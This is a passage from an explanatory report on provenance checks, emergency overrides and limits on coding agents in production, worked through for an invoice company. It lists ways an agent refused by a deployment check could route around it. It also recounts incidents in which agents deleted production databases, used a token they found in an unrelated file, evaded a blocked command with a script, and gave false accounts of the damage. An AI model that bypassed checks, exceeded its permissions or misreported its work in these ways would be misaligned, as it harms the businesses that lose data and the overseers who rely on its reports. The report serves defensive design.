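An exception should cover as little as possible. In March 2026 an attacker took over the account of the lead maintainer of axios, a popular JavaScript library, and published version 0.30.4. The maintainers' own version 0.30.3 had no provenance either, so pnpm's rule refuses both. A company that exempted all of axios after the rule refused 0.30.3 would also have let in the attacker's version. Santos-Grueiro found 290 public repositories that exempt whole packages from the rule.

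For an old version of the PDF library with digest P1, the invoice company's exception might look like this:

```text
artefact:     pdf-writer 4.2.1, digest P1
service:      invoice service
missing:      build record
reason:       published in 2021, before npm had provenance
approved by:  release manager
expires:      1 December 2026
```

The expiry date is there so that somebody reconsiders the library, perhaps after a newer version with a provenance record has come out. The library will be no more dangerous on 2 December than the day before. The company should warn the service's owners before the expiry, because it could otherwise block an urgent release.

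### Complete records for 200 dependencies

Suppose the invoice service has 200 dependencies, and each independently has a 99% chance of a complete record. The chance that all 200 are complete is 0.99^200, or about 13%. If the company required complete records for every dependency, about 87 out of 100 such services would be unable to release anything until somebody completed the records, although the average service would have only two incomplete ones. Real coverage is much lower. At the 51.4% that Santos-Grueiro found for popular npm packages, even a service with ten dependencies would have a full set of records only about once in 800 cases.

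The company can instead write rules for each service and each field. Suppose a complete record has ten fields, each independently present 99.9% of the time, so about 99% of records are again complete. The policy for the invoice service might require only three of those fields: the builder, the commit and the build parameters. It might also require records for only six dependencies, such as the base image, the compiler and the library that connects to the payment service.

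| Rule | Calculation | Chance of meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| All ten fields for all 200 dependencies | 0.99^200 | 13% |
| Three fields for all 200 | 0.999^600 | 55% |
| All ten fields for six | 0.99^6 | 94% |
| Three fields for six | 0.999^18 | 98% |

Gaps tend to cluster, so the strict rule is somewhat more workable than the first row suggests. If the 200 dependencies came from 20 projects, and each project documented either all its packages or none, the chance of a complete set would be 0.99^20, or 82%. But a single project's habits could then block many services, as semver's did.

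Leaving out a field such as the build's finishing time barely weakens security. Leaving out 194 dependencies weakens it more, because a malicious PDF library inside D1 could read the same invoices and passwords as the payment library. The company should still pin these dependencies by digest and wait a few days before using new versions. It could then require a provenance record for each dependency once the publisher starts to provide one. It can demand all the required fields for D1 itself from the start, because it controls the platform that writes them.

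### How a permissive route undoes a strict one

An agent that the deployment check has refused may look for another way to finish its task. It needn't be malicious, as GitLab's warning about agents that have trouble pushing code suggests. If the signed route refuses an image without a record, the agent might try one of these:

- It copies the image to an unsigned registry, which the company set up for experiments but which production servers can also use.
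- It starts the image as an internal reporting service, which is exempt from the check but can read the invoice database.
- It calls the emergency route and writes that customers cannot pay.

If any of these other routes works, the invoices are only as well protected as the weakest route to them. Production servers should accept images only from the registry that the check covers. Blocking the refused digest everywhere would not be enough, because the agent could change one byte and get a new digest. The company should exempt only services that have no access to sensitive data or to credentials that would give access to it.

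Two settings that are reasonable on their own can also combine to let releases bypass the evidence check. pnpm can hold back releases younger than a chosen age, and it can skip its evidence check for releases older than a chosen age. If both ages are seven days, pnpm holds back a new release for a week and then installs it without checking its evidence. Santos-Grueiro found 588 public repositories that use both settings along with the evidence rule. In 157 of them, the age at which pnpm skips the check is no longer than the waiting period, so the rule checks only packages exempt from the wait.

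The lockfile, which lists the exact versions a project uses, is another gap. Version 10 of pnpm generally installs what the lockfile lists without applying the evidence rule again, so an agent that can edit the lockfile could add a version that pnpm would otherwise refuse. Since version 11.1.3, pnpm checks the lockfile during installation unless the project turns this off.

### Emergency releases at Google and Forge

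Sometimes waiting for evidence does more harm than deploying without it. Suppose D1 charges customers twice, D0 no longer works with the current database, and the test service is down. An emergency release lets the company put a fix into production without passing the deployment check.

At Google, developers can override the check with an emergency flag, which lets them deploy code that hasn't been reviewed or verifiably built. They can also use the flag if the check itself fails and blocks a deployment. The developer has to give a reason. Google logs the details of the job, including a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. Google's account doesn't mention a second person approving the release beforehand, so the protection comes mainly from those teams finding out soon afterwards.

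Forge needed a bypass because it releases its own code. One of its health checks could send requests in a circle, from the program that ran the check to the service under test and back. The check could fail even when the new version was healthy, and Forge could not rely on its normal process to release the repair. The operators built the repair outside Forge and uploaded it to the hosting provider. They now allow this only when the release system itself is the obstacle and all six conditions hold:

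1. The source is a clean copy of one exact commit.
2. The operator can upload the finished build, which nobody can alter, without sending any users to it.
3. The operator has recorded the current production version as the one to return to.
4. Separate checks confirm the source, the uploaded version, its connections to databases and other resources, and its health.
5. The bypass does not hide an uncertain change to the structure or contents of a database.
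6. The bypass restores only the release system, which then delivers the application in the usual way.

Google's override is broader because it can release any urgent fix to users. Forge's can only be used to repair the release system, so it wouldn't help the invoice company stop double charges while the test service was down. But Forge's override keeps more of the evidence, because the operator still has to identify the source and test the build. Forge has not yet measured how long a recovery takes in a planned drill, so its conditions may be too slow or too hard to meet under pressure.

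The invoice company probably needs both a bypass like Forge's and an override like Google's. An engineer should use the bypass to repair the deployment check if it breaks. An engineer may need the override if customers are losing money and the company has no older image to return to. The override should apply to one digest and one service and expire within hours. By then the company should have replaced the emergency image with one that has passed the normal check.

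### Who may declare an emergency

At Google, only the employees responsible for running a service can deploy it. At the invoice company, this would be the engineer on call. Requiring a second person's approval would make misuse harder, but at three in the morning that person may be asleep while customers are paying twice. The company could let one engineer act alone, alert a colleague at once, and give the colleague an hour to confirm or reverse the release.

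The company should keep the emergency credential away from every agent, because a single mistaken bypass could do a lot of damage. An agent with the credential could notice the double charges and release a fix before the engineer responds. But an agent can write a convincing justification for the override whether or not there is an emergency, and a comment planted in a bug report could falsely claim that there is one. An agent that the check has just refused also has a reason to use the override.

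An agent can still do most of the preparation. It can collect the error reports, propose a fix, build a candidate on the normal platform, list the missing evidence and wake the engineer. The company can also let the agent automatically stop new charges or roll back to an older image that still meets the policy, because neither step puts unchecked code into production.

Agents also need to recognise when the fault is not in their own work. Forge warns that an agent asked to retry a deployment will keep changing the application if the error message seems to point there, even when the release system is at fault. If the same error persists after changes to the repository, the branch, the contents and the way the release starts, Forge requires the agent to stop editing, preserve the exact state of the source and report the shared component that is probably failing.

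## What can an agent change in production without deploying an artefact?

A coding agent with the database password can change production data without a release. It could delete every invoice with one command while D1 kept running under the same digest. An emergency release, by contrast, skips the deployment check on purpose and leaves a log entry.

### Eight routes around the check

The company can write some of these changes as immutable files with digests, which a person reviews and a controller applies. For the others, it has to limit what the agent's credentials can do.

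| Route | Example | Can the company freeze the change? | What permissions have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database commands | The agent deletes old invoices | Yes, as a script, but the data keep changing | Deny the agent write access to production data |
| Cloud control interfaces | It deletes the disk that holds the database | Yes, as a plan that lists every resource affected | Withhold the right to delete |
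| Feature flags | It turns off the new rounding | Yes, as a flag with its old and new values | Let the agent switch off only named features |
| Remote configuration | It changes the source of tax rates | Yes, as a versioned file | Let only the controller write settings |
| Secrets | It replaces the payment key | Partly, because reviewers should not see the value | Restrict reading as well as writing |
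| Traffic rules | It sends customers to another program | Yes, as a list of addresses and targets | Let only the controller apply the list |
| Scripts on a live server | It runs a clean-up script | Partly, because the effect depends on what the script finds | Deny the agent a login on production servers |
| Packages published elsewhere | It uploads a library from its own account | Only on publishing routes the company controls | Withhold publishing credentials and limit outgoing connections |

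Forge freezes traffic rules in this way. A project can keep its proposed rules in a repository file. According to SmolForge, Forge reads that file at one exact commit and shows an administrator which addresses each rule would capture. In one mode, for example, a rule for `/archive` also captures `/archive-old`. The administrator imports the digest of the reviewed file, but the hosting provider's settings don't change until someone applies the rules in a separate step. If the file leaves out an existing route, Forge keeps it, so an incomplete file can't take a service offline.

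For a secret such as the new payment key, the frozen request can give the version number that the secret store assigned. A hash of a short secret would be a poor substitute, because an attacker could hash guesses until one matched. The reviewer still has to trust the store about what that version of the key contains.

Freezing a script protects less than freezing an image. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports on an agent that had to clear out a test copy of a developer's files. The copy contained 614 links to folders of live files, and the agent followed them and deleted 48,218 of those files. The story is based on a Reddit post that is no longer online. A reviewer who had read the clean-up commands beforehand could have missed the danger, because it depended on where the links led on that computer.

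The invoice company's check also can't protect people who install a package its agent has published. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that one of its models had published a malicious package during a misconfigured evaluation. To protect the people who installed that package, a check had to run on their systems, not on Anthropic's.

### Three deletions

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security, and its count is a poor measure of how often such damage happens. Three of the better-documented cases involve deleted databases.

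In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software. The agent deleted his live database even though he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything. Lemkin complained that the agent then invented reports and user data and claimed that recovery was impossible (SFist, 2025). He tried a rollback anyway and recovered his data, as Vanlightly recounts. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent in development had deleted production data, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

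Provenance would not have prevented this deletion, because the agent deployed nothing. A build record could at most have shown which code was running at the time. Lemkin needed a database command log that the agent could not write to, because the agent's own account of the damage was wrong.

The second deletion involved Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description. It lists the resources it manages in a state file. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes losing the course platform of his online school, DataTalks.Club, on 26 February 2026. He had moved to a new laptop without the state file, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began to create everything again. Grigorev stopped it and asked his agent, Claude Code, to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an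 archive from the old laptop. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the new state file with the one for the live platform, and then proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to finish. Grigorev didn't notice the swap and let the command run.

It deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic backups. Amazon's cloud service had kept a hidden copy and restored the database from it 24 hours later.

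A frozen candidate could well have prevented this. Terraform can save a plan to a file and apply exactly that plan later, and it rejects the plan if the state has changed in between. If the agent had saved its deletion plan before the swap, Terraform would have rejected it. A plan saved after the swap would have listed the course database, but someone would still have had to read it. Grigorev now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. A record of the state file's digest would also have helped him afterwards by showing when the file changed.

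PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its production database in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that an agent in the code editor Cursor was working in the staging environment when a credential failed to match. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume with a single request to Railway, the hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups. Customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. When Crane wrote, about 30 hours later, he had restored only a three-month-old backup. Railway has since recovered the data, according to its account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

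Provenance for PocketOS's software would have made no difference here either. The request looked the same to Railway as one from an ordinary deployment script. Giving the agent its own token would have let investigators tell the two apart, but a token with the same permissions would still have allowed the deletion.

PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it covered the whole account. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited, whereas Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment. Abdelwahab accepts that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging might have stopped the agent. But none of these limits would have restricted the token to managing web addresses, because they control where a token works, not what it can do there.

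### Limiting what the agent can reach

After the SaaStr deletion, Replit began separating development databases from production ones, as Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports. According to Replit's documentation, the agent's sessions now receive the address of the development database, and only the published application receives the production address. The agent can still read production data through a read-only copy, which may be slightly out of date.

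Blocking individual commands is weaker. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev mentions a post about an agent that could not run a blocked deletion command, so it wrote a Python script that did the same thing. In July 2026, Prisma (2026), which makes database tools, extended its "AI safety checkpoint" to another command that can cause data loss. This may prevent accidents with that command, but an agent with the database password can send the same deletion through a different program.

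A locked release pipeline doesn't help if the agent can work outside it. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes a company whose pipeline could run only two safe database commands. An agent working outside the pipeline found the production address in a settings file in its folder and wiped the database. The investigators ruled out the pipeline by reading all its database workflows. Provenance records could help investigators do this by showing which version of the workflow each release had used.

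He and Yu assume that the infrastructure accepts changes only from their broker, the component that carries out approved actions. At PocketOS, Railway's interface accepted changes from anyone with the token, so a broker would have given no protection while the agent could reach that token.

Amazon and the press disagree about what caused a similar incident. According to The Decoder, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a live system in December 2025, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". In a statement published in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon blames "misconfigured access controls", not AI. Both explanations could be true, since the agent needed overly broad permissions to do this.

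Permissions will sometimes be wrong, so deletions should also be reversible. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its API carried them out immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the API and now also delays the deletion of backups. Grigorev keeps backup copies that Terraform does not manage. Every night a program restores the latest backup into a new database and runs a query to confirm that it works.

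### A database migration as a fixed file

A migration is a script that changes a database's structure or contents. Suppose D1 needs a new column, `total_tax`, and the agent proposes a migration that adds the column and fills it in for draft invoices:

```sql
ALTER TABLE invoices ADD COLUMN total_tax numeric(12,2);

UPDATE invoices
SET total_tax = round(net_total * tax_rate, 2)
WHERE status = 'draft';
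```

The agent has no password for the production database. It commits the file, and the company's test service restores last night's backup, runs the file on that copy and signs the result. The proposal then looks like this, where F1 and H1 stand for full hash values:

```text
file:             add-total-tax.sql, digest F1
target:           production invoice database
expected schema:  digest H1
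dry run:          on the backup from 02:00, 5 October
                  12,400 drafts updated in 9 seconds, no errors
limits:           at most 13,000 drafts and 30 seconds
final condition:  no draft has an empty total_tax
```

The schema defines the database's tables, columns and constraints. The test service writes the schema out in a fixed order and hashes the text to get H1.

To decide who must approve the proposal, the company can score its risk with the weighted sum that He and Yu use:

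```text
R = αB + βP + γD + δI + ηU
```

B is the number of systems affected, P the extra privileges needed, D the sensitivity of the data, I the difficulty of reversing the change and U the uncertainty of the evidence. Security engineers set the weights by replaying past incidents. Adding `total_tax` would score low on I, but a later migration that deletes `line_tax` would score high and should probably require a second reviewer.

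At 10:30, half an hour before D1's release, the controller applies the approved migration.

1. It hashes the file and confirms that the approval and the dry-run result both name F1, H1 and the production database.
2. It opens a transaction, a group of changes that the database either keeps or discards as a whole, and locks the invoice table.
3. It hashes the live schema and stops if the result is not H1.
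4. It runs the file, counts the updated drafts and tests the final condition.
5. If the run broke a limit or the condition fails, it discards the changes. Otherwise it keeps them and signs a statement with F1, the schema digests before and after, and the number of drafts.

The controller has to reject any file that contains its own `COMMIT` command, because that would make the changes permanent before step 5. The method also depends on the database software. PostgreSQL can undo a new column as part of a transaction, but MySQL generally can't.

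The dry run must not have access to production. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to a website's live database in July 2026. The agent ran a Prisma command that compares versions of a schema, and gave it the live address as its "shadow database". Prisma empties a shadow database before using it, so the command reset all 22 tables. It then rebuilt the schema from an outdated folder of migrations that lacked two of the tables, so those two disappeared. People can make this mistake too. *Production Data Loss* (yura250292, 2026) describes the same command wiping a company's database in May and does not mention an agent.

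In the invoice company's design, this mistake could empty only the restored copy. Comparing schema digests before the run would also have shown that the folder was outdated, because a schema without those two tables has a different digest.

### What the dry run cannot settle

H1 covers the structure of the database but not its contents. The company could hash the contents too, but if customers create 20 drafts an hour, that hash would be out of date after about three minutes. The controller would reject nearly every migration unless the company stopped customers from using the service between the dry run and the change.

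The proposal therefore allows a range. By 10:30 customers may have added 170 drafts since the backup, bringing the total to 12,570, within the limit of 13,000. But the limit would also let through 430 drafts created by a faulty import at 10:00. Somebody has to choose how wide the range is, as with the margin that He and Yu's broker allows.

New drafts may also contain values that the backup did not. If a draft from 10:15 has no tax rate, its `total_tax` stays empty, and the final condition makes the controller discard the migration. If someone entered the rate as 19 instead of 0.19, the calculated tax is 100 times the correct amount, but the migration still passes every check.

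The nine seconds are uncertain too, because nobody was using the copy. On the live system, the controller may have to wait for customers' changes to finish before it can lock the table. Customers then can't open or save invoices until the migration ends. The 30-second limit caps this interruption, but on a busy morning it could also make the migration fail repeatedly.

Even a successful migration is incomplete within minutes. D0 runs until 11:00 and doesn't support `total_tax`, so it creates about ten more drafts without a value. If a customer edits an older draft, D0 updates the net total but leaves the tax calculated at 10:30. The company has to recalculate the tax on these drafts once D1 has replaced D0. It can't reuse F1, because the column already exists and the live schema no longer matches H1, so the agent has to propose a new file with its own dry run.
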